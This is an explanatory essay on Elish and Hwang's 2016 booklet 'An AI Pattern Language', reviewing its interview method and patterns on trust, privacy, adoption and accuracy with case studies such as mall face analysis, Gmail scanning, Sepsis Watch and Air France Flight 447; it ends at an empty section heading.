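# Elish and Hwang's "An AI Pattern Language" (2016): how practitioners handled trust, privacy, adoption and accuracy

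## What the booklet is and how it was made

*An AI Pattern Language* (2016) is a short book by Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang about the social problems that people run into when they build and sell artificial intelligence. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, published it on 29 September 2016. Elish and Hwang interviewed practitioners, meaning people who design, build, sell, fund or run intelligent systems. The booklet uses "intelligent system" broadly to mean a product that infers, predicts or acts partly on its own, with examples from music recommenders to self-driving cars. Elish and Hwang sorted what they heard into four challenges, such as protecting privacy, and thirteen patterns, which are named responses to recurring problems. The patterns describe what interviewees did or believed. Elish and Hwang do not necessarily recommend them, although most of the titles sound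 like advice ("Be Patient", "Establish a Baseline").

The booklet has 52 black-and-white pages, each 5.7 by 7.9 inches, and readers could buy it in print or download it as a PDF. The publisher's catalogue gives the September date, while Data & Society's project site for the research lists the booklet under 6 October, a week later.

### The authors and the initiative

The booklet came out of the Intelligence & Autonomy Initiative, which Data & Society ran from 2014 to 2018. According to Data & Society's *Intelligence and Autonomy*, the researchers wanted to move debates about AI away from "utopian dreaming or dystopian fears" and towards the historical and social settings in which systems are built and operate. One study looked at how platforms like Uber could indirectly enable employment discrimination. Another examined the history of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots for what it implied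 about legal responsibility when a machine is in control. The initiative also commissioned science fiction stories and used them as scenarios at a 2015 meeting of people from different fields.

The MacArthur Foundation and Microsoft Research funded the start of the initiative, and the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund later added research money. In its episode notes to a talk on *An AI Pattern Language*, Data & Society credits only MacArthur with funding the booklet. The Microsoft connection still matters because one of the few interviewees with a named employer was a lead designer on Cortana, Microsoft's personal assistant.

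Elish was a doctoral candidate in anthropology at Columbia University and had a master's degree in comparative media studies from MIT. Elish's dissertation was about military drones and how operating them was changing ideas of skill, honour and service in the United States, according to the announcement of Data & Society's talk *An AI Pattern Language*. In March 2016, six months before the booklet, Elish published a working paper on "moral crumple zones", a term for people who take the blame when an automated system fails although they had little control over it. In an article that June, Elish argued that ethnographers, who study people by observing and talking to them at length, had a part to play in designing autonomous systems, and the booklet is close to a trial of that idea.

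Hwang wrote on a wider range of subjects in the same years, including Uber and Lyft drivers (with Alex Rosenblat) and how politicians should and should not use Twitter bots (with Samuel Woolley). Elish and Hwang had already written a paper together in 2015, *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, in which they traced accountability in automated aviation with driverless cars in mind.

The booklet appeared in the same month as the first AI Now report, which grew out of a symposium in New York on 7 July 2016. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired the event, according to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium*. The AI Now Institute describes a closed workshop of 100 experts followed by a public evening, one of four workshops in a White House initiative on the future of AI. The report covered inequality, labour, ethics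 and healthcare, and made recommendations to those who produce, use and govern AI. Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017), in *AI Now 2017 Report*, treat it as the first of a series. The two groups overlapped, since Crawford was also a Data & Society affiliate. That October, according to Data & Society's *Library*, Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote about the risks of AI in Nature, and another affiliate, Wilneida Negrón, commented on the Partnership on AI, a new body that large technology companies had set up. AI Now gathered experts to discuss what AI might do to society, while Elish and Hwang asked the people making the products what they were already doing about it.

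### The interviews

Data & Society dates the interviews to 2015 and 2016, and the episode notes speak of two years of research and conversations. The best clue to what the authors asked comes from David Weinberger, who took live notes of a short talk by Elish for Joho the Blog's *Perspectives on community and AI*. By these notes, Elish and Hwang wanted to build bridges between academics and businesses, and they asked designers what they saw as their own responsibility for the social implications of their work. Elish mentioned having met designers who thought it might be good if a phone ran faster when its owner yelled at it. Such a phone would teach children to yell at things, and Elish wanted to know in what kind of setting a designer comes to find the idea reasonable. (Weinberger warns readers that live notes paraphrase badly and leave things out.)

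The patterns and quotations below come from Elish and Hwang's web edition of *An AI Pattern Language*. It includes all thirteen patterns, but not the number of interviewees or how the authors chose them. The quoted speakers are identified by 21 different job descriptions, some of which could easily fit the same person. Two describe founders of facial recognition companies, two describe San Francisco investors, and four describe founders of machine learning firms. The number of people quoted is therefore probably in the high teens, and the authors may well have interviewed others they did not quote.

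Of the 21 descriptions, seven are of founders and three are of investors, so nearly half are of people with a direct stake in a company's success. The others are of three engineers, two designers, two product managers, two salespeople, a researcher on autonomous vehicles and an analyst who worked for the city of San Francisco. Where an entry mentions a location, it is San Francisco, Silicon Valley, New York or Miami, although the vehicle researcher's employer had its headquarters on the other side of the world. The only employers named are Microsoft, IBM and the city of San Francisco.

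This makes the booklet's words for quantity harder to interpret. Elish and Hwang attribute views to "a number of interviewees", to "several", to "a few", and once to everyone they interviewed. They also say they believe these views are "significant and widely held". They may be right, but "several" out of eighteen is a different finding from "several" out of eighty, and if they found their interviewees through personal contacts, shared opinions would be less surprising than in a broader sample. The entries also don't compare the interviews with other evidence, such as a product test or a user survey, so a founder's statement that a design choice reassured customers is good evidence only that the founder thought so.

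Interviews were still a sensible choice for the question Elish and Hwang were asking. Understanding how practitioners reason about privacy requires hearing them explain it at some length and in their own words. The quotations are often franker than a company's public statements would be. One sales manager, for instance, calls a firm's strong response on privacy "a sales tactic", a remark that a survey with fixed answers would have been unlikely to produce.

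### Alexander's pattern language

The booklet's title and format come from *A Pattern Language*, a 1977 handbook for building anything from a region to a window seat, by the architect and design theorist Christopher Alexander and five colleagues at the Center for Environmental Structure in Berkeley. Shafaieh and Janik (2019), in a Harvard guide also titled *A Pattern Language*, describe the handbook as having over 1,100 pages and 253 patterns in three parts: towns, buildings and construction.

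In *A Quiet Defense of Patterns*, Brooker quotes Alexander's full definition, in which a pattern describes a problem that occurs over and over in our environment, and then "the core of the solution to that problem". Alexander wanted people to be able to use a solution a million times "without ever doing it the same way twice", so a pattern has to fix what is essential and leave the rest open. For example, the pattern for arranging a house around natural light and dark is to lay out the rooms so that people move toward the light on their way to important places, such as seats, entrances and stairs. The builder decides the size of the windows and the shape of the stairs.

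Each entry goes through the same parts in the same order. *Alexandrian Form*, a page on a programmers' wiki, lists them from the introduction to Alexander's book:

1. a picture of a typical example;
2. a paragraph of context, which, in the passage that Industrial Logic quotes, explains how the pattern helps to complete certain larger ones;
3. a headline in bold with the essence of the problem in a sentence or two;
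4. the body, which is the longest part and holds the background, the reasons and the variations;
5. the solution, again in bold;
6. a labelled diagram of the solution;
7. links to the smaller patterns that can follow.

The links at the two ends of each pattern make the collection a language, since they show how to combine patterns as a speaker combines words. Alexander's introduction illustrates this with a porch, in a passage reproduced in the University of Kent's *The Engineer's Sketch-Book A Pattern Language*. The porch's platform happened to be the right height for sitting, so it already satisfied Front Door Bench (pattern 242). Three columns had to stay because they held up the old roof, so the builders shaped the platform around them, following Columns at the Corners (212), and the columns then marked off the places where people would gather. The flower boxes beside the bench followed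 Raised Flowers (245), and the assorted old chairs followed Different Chairs (251).

Programmers borrowed the idea in the 1990s, most famously in the book *Design Patterns*, and argued about it for years afterwards. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, defends the borrowing for reasons that also help to explain what Elish and Hwang wanted to achieve. He argues that people who know the same named patterns find it easier to talk to each other, even if they only want to reject one. Writing the names down also lets newcomers join conversations that a close team would otherwise keep to itself, by accident or on purpose. Brooker adds that anyone who claims to have a complete list of patterns is probably wrong.

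### What Elish and Hwang kept and what they changed

Elish and Hwang took from Alexander the aim of a common language for problems and possible solutions that turn up in different contexts and at different scales. They say they also drew on the 1977 book's accessible form and its values of equity and mutual responsibility. The form shows in the short entries and their plain, memorable titles. The values are less visible, and only one title, "Demonstrate Fair and Equal Treatment", addresses equity directly.

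| Challenge | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Assuring Users Perceive Good Intentions | 1. Show the Man Behind the Curtain<br>2. Open Up the Black Box<br>3. Demonstrate Fair and Equal Treatment |
| Protecting Privacy | 4. Data Security Is the Foundation<br>5. Establish a Catch and Release Data Pattern<br>6. Tailor Expectations to Context<br>7. Be Patient<br>8. Ignore the Anxiety Around Privacy: It's a Red Herring |
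| Establishing Successful and Long-term Adoption | 9. Always Ask: Who is Being Made the Hero?<br>10. Plan for the Role of Human Resources |
| Demonstrating Accuracy and Reliability | 11. Explain the Conditions of Accuracy<br>12. Prove Success by Showing Failure<br>13. Establish a Baseline |

The entries are structured quite differently from Alexander's. In each pattern, Alexander states a problem, argues about it and arrives at a solution. Elish and Hwang put the problem one level up, in a challenge that several patterns share. Their entries are mostly quotations, with a few sentences to introduce the speaker and draw out the point. "Be Patient" is little more than one investor's opinion. The booklet also has almost no links between patterns. The thirteen entries of the web edition contain a single cross-reference, from pattern 12 back to pattern 2.

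Because the entries record opinions, they can also contradict each other. Patterns 4 and 8 are listed under the same challenge, but a company could not fully follow both, since Pattern 4 treats worry about privacy as something to design for and Pattern 8 treats it as a mistake. Alexander's patterns are meant to work together in one building, whereas Elish and Hwang's are closer to a list of positions that people in the industry held, and a reader has to choose among them.

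*An AI Pattern Language* describes its set of patterns as an experiment and as "neither comprehensive nor proscriptive". (Elish and Hwang surely meant "prescriptive", the word used in a book listing, since "proscriptive" would mean that the patterns forbid things.) They held that AI "is not out of our control", and their stated purpose was to draw attention to the choices people make when they develop and deploy technology, so a bad choice is as useful an example as a good one.

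Elish and Hwang's own opinion is sometimes hard to find. In the entry on context they say directly that privacy is a relation and not a fixed attribute. Elsewhere a single word is the only sign of their view, as when they report that all their interviewees, "unsurprisingly", thought their own software was generally better than humans at the same task. Several entries have no such sign and end with the interviewee's view.

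The challenges are slanted because of whom Elish and Hwang asked. Each names something a company needs to get its product accepted. The first is the clearest case because it concerns whether users perceive good intentions, and a company could in principle create that perception without having good intentions.

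## Winning users' trust and handling their data

Patterns 1 to 3 are ways of getting users to believe that a company means well, whether or not it does. Trust is a person's attitude toward a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. For *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven AI practitioners and seven people affected by AI-assisted decisions, in fields like medicine and finance, and the practitioners drew this distinction themselves. Some of the booklet's patterns make it easier than others for a deployer, the organisation that puts a system into use, to gain trust without deserving it.

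### Making people and inferences visible

"Show the Man Behind the Curtain" (Pattern 1) comes from a product manager at a music recommendation company. While designing a feature that suggests new music each week, the team realised that it had to "not feel creepy", so they presented it as a weekly gift from a company "powered by people". The manager added that "like a human, the product can have good weeks and bad weeks". The comparison is convenient for the company because people forgive a friend's bad suggestion more easily than a machine's.

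Vereschak and colleagues found that trust in an AI system depended strongly on the other people involved, more than on the system's own characteristics. The evidence is limited, because their sample was small and they recruited it partly through colleagues and friends. Their interviewees also had a different kind of person in mind from the people who work on a playlist. A patient who doubts an AI-based recommendation can question the doctor or find another one, but a listener can't do much with the knowledge that people were involved in a playlist.

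This is also the easiest of the three trust patterns to fake. Almost any recommender is "powered by people" in some sense, since people write the code and other listeners' habits supply the data. The manager's remarks leave open whether anyone at the company chose the songs. (In *The Wizard of Oz*, where the phrase comes from, the man behind the curtain is a fraud.)

"Open Up the Black Box" (Pattern 2) requires more of a company. Microsoft's Cortana had a "notebook" that listed the inferences the assistant used, and users could "go and adjust them, turn them off, or delete them". The lead designer told Elish and Hwang that GPS and other data soon revealed roughly where a user lived and worked. Users thought this was neat but found it "super creepy" when Cortana used the information without talking to them first. More of them wanted to adjust things than the team had expected.

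The notebook is a good answer to those complaints because people know where they live and work, so they can see at once whether an entry is right. They can also remove it if they don't want Cortana to have it. But they still depend on Microsoft to list everything and to be open about what it does with each entry. The designer also said some inferences are "just creepy" when users see them spelled out. A company that learns this can stop making the inference or ask permission first, but it is cheapest to keep making it and leave it out of the notebook.

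In the same entry, a founder wanted a machine learning start-up to earn trust through a different kind of openness, as Wikipedia and open-source software do. Most Wikipedia readers never check a citation, but they know that other people can and do. A private notebook doesn't get this scrutiny, since only one user sees it and nobody compares it with anyone else's. The Wikipedia approach also has a weakness, because a small company can open its process to everyone and still find that no outsider looks at it.

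Both approaches assume that seeing more of a system helps people to judge it. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainability pitfalls*, give a reason for doubt. They went back to an earlier experiment in which participants imagined that they were space explorers trapped in a dome, and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch supplies. All three robots took identical actions and differed only in how they explained them:

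- one gave reasons in ordinary language;
- one announced each action without a reason;
- one displayed bare numbers, called Q values, which estimate how good each available action is but not why.

The experimenters didn't tell participants what the numbers were. They had included the third robot as a plain comparison for the other two and didn't expect it to impress anyone, but it impressed people both with and without a background in AI. Participants with the background rated it the least understandable robot but also the more intelligent one, and one of them wrote that maths had "an aura of intelligence". Some thought they could act on the numbers later, although Q values can't show why a robot went wrong. Participants without the background took their inability to read the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent.

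Ehsan and Riedl call this an explainability pitfall, an unintended harmful effect of an explanation. They contrast it with a dark pattern, where a designer sets out to trick people, but note that someone who knows about a pitfall can turn it into a dark pattern. The participants only watched videos and had nothing at stake, so the experiment can't show how much people would rely on such a robot in practice. Still, it is good evidence that an explanation can raise people's trust without giving them better reason for it.

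I would expect Cortana's notebook to do better than the numbers, because users can compare its entries with what they already know.

The risk is greater with a confidence score or a technical diagram, which most users can't check. Ehsan and Riedl suggest explanations that make people stop and think, for example by asking what the system would have done in a slightly different situation.

### Treating customers equally

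Pattern 3, "Demonstrate Fair and Equal Treatment", comes from the founder of a start-up that manages share portfolios automatically. The founder had a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal obligation to act in the clients' interests, and was thinking about a detail few of them would ever notice. When all the clients are buying the same share, the program has to place someone's order first, and placing orders alphabetically gives the same people a slight advantage every time.

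In an invented example, 100 clients each buy 100 shares per round, every order raises the price by one cent, and the price returns to its starting point before the next round. The first client pays the starting price, and the last pays 99 cents more per share, or $99 more in total. If the order is fixed, the same client is last every time and after 250 rounds (about a year of trading days) has paid $24,750 more than the first client and $12,375 more than the average one.

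The founder solved this by drawing a new random order each time, "like pulling numbers from a hat". Each client can then expect to pay $49.50 above the starting price per round. After 250 rounds, some clients will still have paid more than others, but about 95% will have paid a total within $900 of the average.

| Method (invented figures) | First client on the list, extra cost over 250 rounds | Last client on the list, extra cost over 250 rounds |
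|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | $0 | $24,750 |
| New random order each round | about $12,375 | about $12,375 |
| One average price for everyone | $12,375 | $12,375 |

With random ordering, the clients together still pay $4,950 above the starting price in each round, because they are all buying the same thing at the same time. One client also still pays $99 more than another in each round, so a client who trades only once has the same chance of a good price as everyone else but may get a bad one. Pooling the orders and charging everyone the average price would remove the luck but wouldn't reduce the total cost. Neither method helps if the strategy is poor, or if the firm buys for itself before it buys for its clients.

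Unlike the first pattern, this one requires a change to the product, and an auditor with the trading records could check it. But the founder's company had only two employees, who wrote the code and reviewed it themselves. The pattern also covers only fairness among customers, not fairness to other people a system affects.

### Securing data and throwing it away

Privacy was nearly always the first issue that interviewees raised when Elish and Hwang asked about the social side of adoption. The five privacy patterns conflict on whether the worry deserves a response at all. That is reasonable in a catalogue of what practitioners believe, but a deployer has to choose, partly by guessing what people will mind in ten years. A company that discards data gives up whatever it might have done with it later, for little benefit if people are about to stop caring about privacy.

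"Data Security Is the Foundation" (Pattern 4) is the least controversial of the five. Most interviewees saw security and privacy as closely connected, with security making privacy possible. The sales manager who called a strong response on privacy a sales tactic wanted customers to see the firm as a "trusted advisor" who could ease their concerns. Treating security as the basis of privacy makes sense, since a promise about how a company will use data means little if anyone can steal it. But security only keeps outsiders away from the data, and many privacy complaints, including the ones about Gmail below, are about what the company itself does with it.

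"Establish a Catch and Release Data Pattern" (Pattern 5) limits the data a company keeps. The founder of a facial recognition firm in Miami described a shop camera that finds certain points on a face, estimates the person's age and sex from them, and immediately discards the image. Only a line like "Female, 42, at this location" leaves the device or the shop. The firm also kept each retailer's data separate, although the founder admitted that retailers could share it among themselves. The motive was commercial: "There is very little money to be made in creeping people out."

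Canadian regulators later investigated a very similar system. In the summer of 2018 Cadillac Fairview, one of North America's largest owners of shopping malls, ran face analysis software in the touch-screen directories of 12 malls. The cameras were behind the glass at the edge of the screen, where visitors would not easily notice them. Someone in Calgary photographed a directory displaying code with the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer" and posted the picture on Reddit. The company told investigators that it kept only anonymous estimates of age and gender, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020).

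The software did delete the images, as the company said, overwriting each one after a few milliseconds. But first it converted the face into a set of numbers, to tell apart people standing at the same screen. It sent each set to Mappedin, the firm that supplied the directories, along with the age and gender estimates, the location and the time. Investigators found 5,061,324 of these sets of numbers in Mappedin's database. Mappedin couldn't explain why it had collected them, and said that the person who wrote the code had left. The server was no longer in use, but it started up again readily with all the data on it.

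Such numbers can identify a person in another photograph, so the regulators treated them as sensitive, though they found no evidence that anyone had used them that way. The case is useful to anyone who wants to copy the pattern because the problem was in a by-product that the people describing the system had left out. Cadillac Fairview had hired a professor to examine the software, who looked at parts of the code and concluded that the stored estimates were anonymous. The investigators learned otherwise by looking in the database. The Miami founder may well have described that firm's product correctly, but Cadillac Fairview gave a similar description and it was incomplete.

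The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial partners would still have objected if Cadillac Fairview had deleted everything perfectly. They accepted that an estimate of age and gender is not personal information on its own. In their view, though, capturing a face, even for a few milliseconds, does collect personal information, and the company should have asked visitors to opt in first. Cadillac Fairview relied on a passage about 2,300 words into its 5,000-word privacy policy. The stickers on the mall doors mentioned video recording only for "safety and security". The company disagreed with the findings. It had already switched the software off, and it deleted the numbers, but it refused to promise that it would get opt-in consent if it used the software again.

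The stickers illustrate "Tailor Expectations to Context" (Pattern 6) well. People in a mall expect security cameras but not a map that estimates their age. One interviewee behind this pattern researched self-driving cars for a company that would ship the same car to dozens of countries, where people have different ideas of what is private. The law varies too, sometimes within one country. Cadillac Fairview had cited a paper by Ontario's privacy commissioner in its defence, but the paper concerned an Ontario law that covers only recorded information, and the laws in this case were not limited in that way.

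The pattern is easy to abuse. Another founder of a facial recognition company told Elish and Hwang that privacy is "not always as important" to people in emerging markets as in the United States. That may be true, but a company that sells facial recognition has an interest in believing it. People may also complain less because they have no regulator to complain to or because they don't know about the cameras, just as the Canadian visitors didn't complain until somebody saw the code on the screen.

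### Waiting for the worry to pass

"Be Patient" (Pattern 7) is more a forecast than a design. An investor in financial technology bet that "over the long span of time" people would become much more willing to give information to companies and governments. The forecast has no date, so it is almost impossible to disprove, and it gives deployers little guidance on what to do in the meantime.

Pattern 8, "Ignore the Anxiety Around Privacy: It's a Red Herring", goes further, and its two main speakers give different reasons for dismissing privacy concerns. A New York venture capitalist argued that democracy needs mutual trust, so society should move to transparency and "post-privacy". On this view, distrust of government leads people to lock down their devices and eventually produces the totalitarian government they fear. The argument doesn't show that the trust would be mutual. In the free flow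 of information the investor describes, "a lot more is known about each individual", but nothing makes companies or governments more open in return.

The other speaker, the founder of a leading machine learning company, gave an example that can be checked. When Gmail launched, people objected that Google's software read their mail to choose ads. "But it is a machine reading it, not a human," the founder said. "And now no one cares."

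Some people did object to Gmail's scanning at the time. Fortune (2017) reported that a 2015 lawsuit on behalf of people who wrote to Gmail addresses from other email providers was still running in March 2017. These people had never agreed to Google's terms. Critics also rejected the founder's distinction between machines and humans, and compared the scanning to a phone company listening in on calls.

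Three months later, Greene (2017), who ran Google's cloud business, announced in *As G Suite gains traction in the enterprise* that later that year Google would stop scanning free Gmail accounts to personalise advertisements. Greene presented the change as bringing the free service into line with the paid one, which Google already didn't scan for advertising. According to IT Pro's *Google stops scanning email in bid to win corporate customers*, some businesses had been confused about the difference and had raised privacy concerns.

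So the founder was wrong that no one cared, but had a point about ordinary users. Gmail had more than 1.2 billion of them by then, and the scanning hadn't driven them away, though some may have minded and stayed because changing an email address is a nuisance. Paying companies seem to have been the customers whose worries mattered, as the sales manager in Pattern 4 would have predicted.

The argument started again when Google added its Gemini AI to Gmail. Two users sued, alleging that Google had switched Gemini features on for all Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts around 10 October 2025, after previously letting people opt in, according to National Law Review's *SILENT SWITCH?* (2025). A federal judge dismissed the case in July 2026 because the users hadn't shown that Gemini had affected their own data, Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) reports.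 Wen, a lawyer writing on the blog Inside Class Actions, explains that describing what the tool could do wasn't enough, and that the users could remove any future risk by turning the feature off. The judge let them try again, and they filed an amended complaint in August, according to MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026). The dismissal reveals little about whether people mind, but it shows how hard it is for them to prove harm when they can't see what a system has done with their mail.

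In October 2026 Google also loosened its promise about advertising. Google's *Ads that respect your privacy* had said that the company didn't use data from Drive, Gmail and Photos for ads. Its privacy policy now has an exception for people who choose to share that data with other Google services that have personalised ads, according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026). The exception mostly concerns Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that lets Google's AI look up, say, a hotel booking in someone's inbox before it recommends restaurants. Google may use summaries and inferences from the connected apps to show ads, though it still excludes sensitive subjects such as health and religion.

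Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*, stresses that this is not a return to automatic scanning of everyone's mail. Google now asks for permission first, which it would have no reason to do if nobody cared, though the founder might feel vindicated that a machine is again reading mail partly for advertising. Agreeing to let an AI find a hotel booking is different from agreeing to ads based on it, and Sood suspects that many people who are happy with the first would object to the second. If users later disconnect Gmail, information that Google has already saved may stay in their search history.

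## Bringing the system into people's work and showing that it is accurate

A Gmail user can turn a feature off, but employees usually have to work with whatever system their employer buys. They can still make the system fail by ignoring it. Patterns 9 and 10 are about getting their cooperation, and patterns 11 to 13 are about persuading them, or the customer who pays, that the system works.

### The user as hero

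Pattern 9, "Always Ask: Who is Being Made the Hero?", comes from a human factors engineer at a logistics software start-up, whose job is to fit technology to the people who use it. The engineer told Elish and Hwang that "everybody wants to be the hero of their own story" and will resist an autonomous system that takes that role away. The team therefore wanted autonomy "under the hood" while still "mak[ing] the user feel like they're in control". They developed the software in repeated rounds with a group of farmers who might use it.

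A designer in the same entry started out in an IT department that tried to make people's jobs simpler. The designer came to see this as a mistake, because employees suspect that the company can do without a simple job. They want to be better at their jobs, so the designer preferred to present new software as a way to do more.

The team worked with the farmers while it could still change the product, so the farmers had some real influence on it. Feeling in control is different from having influence, because a designer can create that feeling with a button that does very little. Elish and Hwang approve of the user-centred design in this entry but don't discuss what happens if users feel in control when they aren't.

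### The staff who make it work

"Plan for the Role of Human Resources" (Pattern 10) is about the people an organisation needs once it has bought the software. A salesperson at IBM described a "visionary within the organization" who makes the purchase, "and then reality sets in". Some customers expected something like a new iPhone, ready for calls within a minute, but found that they needed skilled people to fit the system into the organisation, which took time and several attempts. An analyst for the city of San Francisco complained that everyone was talking about big data, but the office used "little data", and the hard part was getting other people to understand it.

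Elish later studied Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina that makes a good test of this pattern. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors can treat but often find hard to recognise early. Every hour, Sepsis Watch estimated how likely each emergency patient was to develop it within the next four hours. An earlier alert system at Duke had shown staff pop-ups, more than 100 a day for some patients, and staff dismissed 86% of them. With Sepsis Watch, nurses from the rapid response team watched the risk scores on a tablet, away from the emergency department, and phoned the doctor in charge about patients at high risk.

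For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors, starting four months after the launch. The nurses had worked out their own ways to make the calls welcome. They grouped patients from the same area into one call and avoided calling at the end of a shift. Some asked first whether it was a good time. Others mentioned a test the doctor had already ordered, to show they had read the patient's chart. When doctors asked why a patient was at high risk, the nurses often couldn't tell them, because the model's output included no reasons. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," one nurse, Dina Sarro, says in a news story republished by Machine Learning Times.

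Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), call this "repair work". The new system disrupted how doctors and nurses dealt with each other, for instance by having nurses prompt doctors who ranked above them, and the nurses repaired those working relationships. Elish and Watkins argue that such work is often hidden and undervalued, although the technology depends on it.

Sepsis Watch supports Pattern 10 but also suggests that the salesperson's version, which covered only the effort of getting a system running, was too narrow. At Duke the work continued with every phone call, and most of the people doing it had not built the system, so a budget for installation alone would not have covered it. The hospital had prepared unusually well. It trained the nurses in person, involved some of them in the design and created a full-time post to work with the staff. Doctors still complained that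 the calls interrupted them without telling them anything new, and the team later stopped requiring calls about patients the doctor had already treated for sepsis or judged not to have it. Nurses also sometimes delayed calls until they had enough information to feel confident.

These interviews can't show whether patients did better, and four of the 15 interviewees had helped to develop the system. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that in-hospital sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments elsewhere introduced a different model. Patients got antibiotics sooner in the roughly 55% of cases where nurses reported alerting a doctor or other provider. That fits the Duke account, but other things may have improved over the same period, and nurses may have reported the most obvious cases. A randomised trial in Thailand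 provides stronger evidence, but only about how quickly patients were treated. With the alerts, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, against about 60% without them. The review that describes the trial, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, covers 11 studies, only three of which measured what happened to care or patients after a hospital started using alerts.

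Pattern 9 also did fairly well at Duke. The nurses took pride in the new role and enjoyed the detective work, and the doctors kept the final decision. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that if a doctor wasn't worried about sepsis, "I don't try to argue with them." But some doctors feared being sued if they dismissed a warning and the patient then developed sepsis.

### Control and blame

The Duke doctors at least had the authority to decide. A user who only feels in control may get the blame when a system fails. The entry on Pattern 9 doesn't discuss this danger, but Elish (2019) does in *Moral Crumple Zones*. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame despite having had only limited control, which protects the technology's reputation.

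One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris in 2009. The plane was an Airbus A330, in which the pilots steer through a computer. In normal operation, the computer overrides any action that would make the plane stall. The accident went as follows:

1. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot can't work without them, so it disconnected, and the computer switched to a mode without protection against stalling.
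2. Alarms sounded, and one of the two junior pilots pulled the stick back, which raised the nose. A synthetic voice announced a stall, meaning that the wings were meeting the air too steeply to hold the plane up. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the pilot kept raising it.
3. The other pilot tried to take over. The controls gave neither of them any physical sign of what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The wings should have met the air at about 3 degrees and would stall at 10, but the angle reached 23.
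4. At 41 degrees the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again, so the right action set off the alarm.
5. Four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, the plane hit the Atlantic. All 228 people on board died.

French investigators found several causes, including the crew's training and the design of the feedback they received, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. CNN didn't mention until the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

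The pilots did make serious mistakes, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover. "Limited control" better describes Elish's other main case, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. For Flight 447, the more convincing point is about the handoff of control between machine and person. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots monitor more than they fly, and they had to take over just when the automation could no longer handle the situation. Elish cites research showing that people's skills fade and attention drops when a machine does most of the work. Google's self-driving car programme changed direction after deciding that it couldn't reasonably solve this problem.

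Elish does not claim that the human operator is blamed for every accident with a machine. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By then investigators had spent months on the cause, whereas reporters look for an explanation immediately after a sudden, well-publicised crash. Elish also notes that automation has made flying much safer overall, so the argument is about who takes the blame, not whether to use autopilots.

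Elish and Hwang (2015) had already argued in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* that American aviation law has a similar mismatch. A federal rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, even when the autopilot gives faulty information. To get an autopilot certified, a manufacturer must allow the pilot three seconds to start correcting a malfunction in climb, cruise or descent, but only one second on approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported these figures.

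In most of the court cases Elish and Hwang describe, manufacturers were not held liable. In 1975 a court blamed the pilot of a small plane for a crash, partly for not using the autopilot. In a 1962 case, the plaintiff argued that a crew had accidentally turned the autopilot off with an unguarded switch and flown into a mountain. The manufacturer won because its manual warned about the switch. Elish and Hwang call the operator a "liability sponge". They also found exceptions, including a manufacturer that lost when there was enough evidence of a defect. They discuss only a handful of cases and don't count wins and losses. Their claim that plaintiffs now very rarely beat autopilot manufacturers comes from two aviation lawyers. Elish and Hwang expected courts to fit driverless cars into existing law in much the same way, and wanted responsibility to extend to the people who design the software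 and its controls.

In the talk on *An AI Pattern Language*, Elish connected this work with the booklet. According to Data & Society's announcement, humans remain integral to AI, although people imagine that it removes the "human factor", and deployers have to plan for the roles people will play. In a later talk on moral crumple zones, Elish also rejected the idea that keeping a "human in the loop" at key places will ensure effective oversight.

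Human overseers can still be effective under the right conditions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Overseers can take over when a system reaches its limits, or catch its errors. The most demanding aim is to step in only when the system is wrong, so that person and machine together do better than either alone. In each case, overseers need to understand when something is wrong and have the power to change it. Gaube and colleagues warn that if overseers have responsibility without that power, the organisation has only an illusion of human control. They also want developers to monitor results over longer periods and retrain or redesign the system, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on the person on duty.

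The Duke doctors met these conditions much better than the Air France pilots. They could examine the patient, order a test and overrule the warning, and they usually had more than a few minutes. Supervising a system is harder when the overseer has no independent view of the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks that weren't designed to find them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the term automation bias for a related tendency to rely too much on a system even when other information contradicts it.

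Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its tasks and the other 29.6%. A company that follows Pattern 9 would learn more by planting some errors and seeing whether users catch them than by asking users whether they feel in control.

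### What an accuracy figure leaves out

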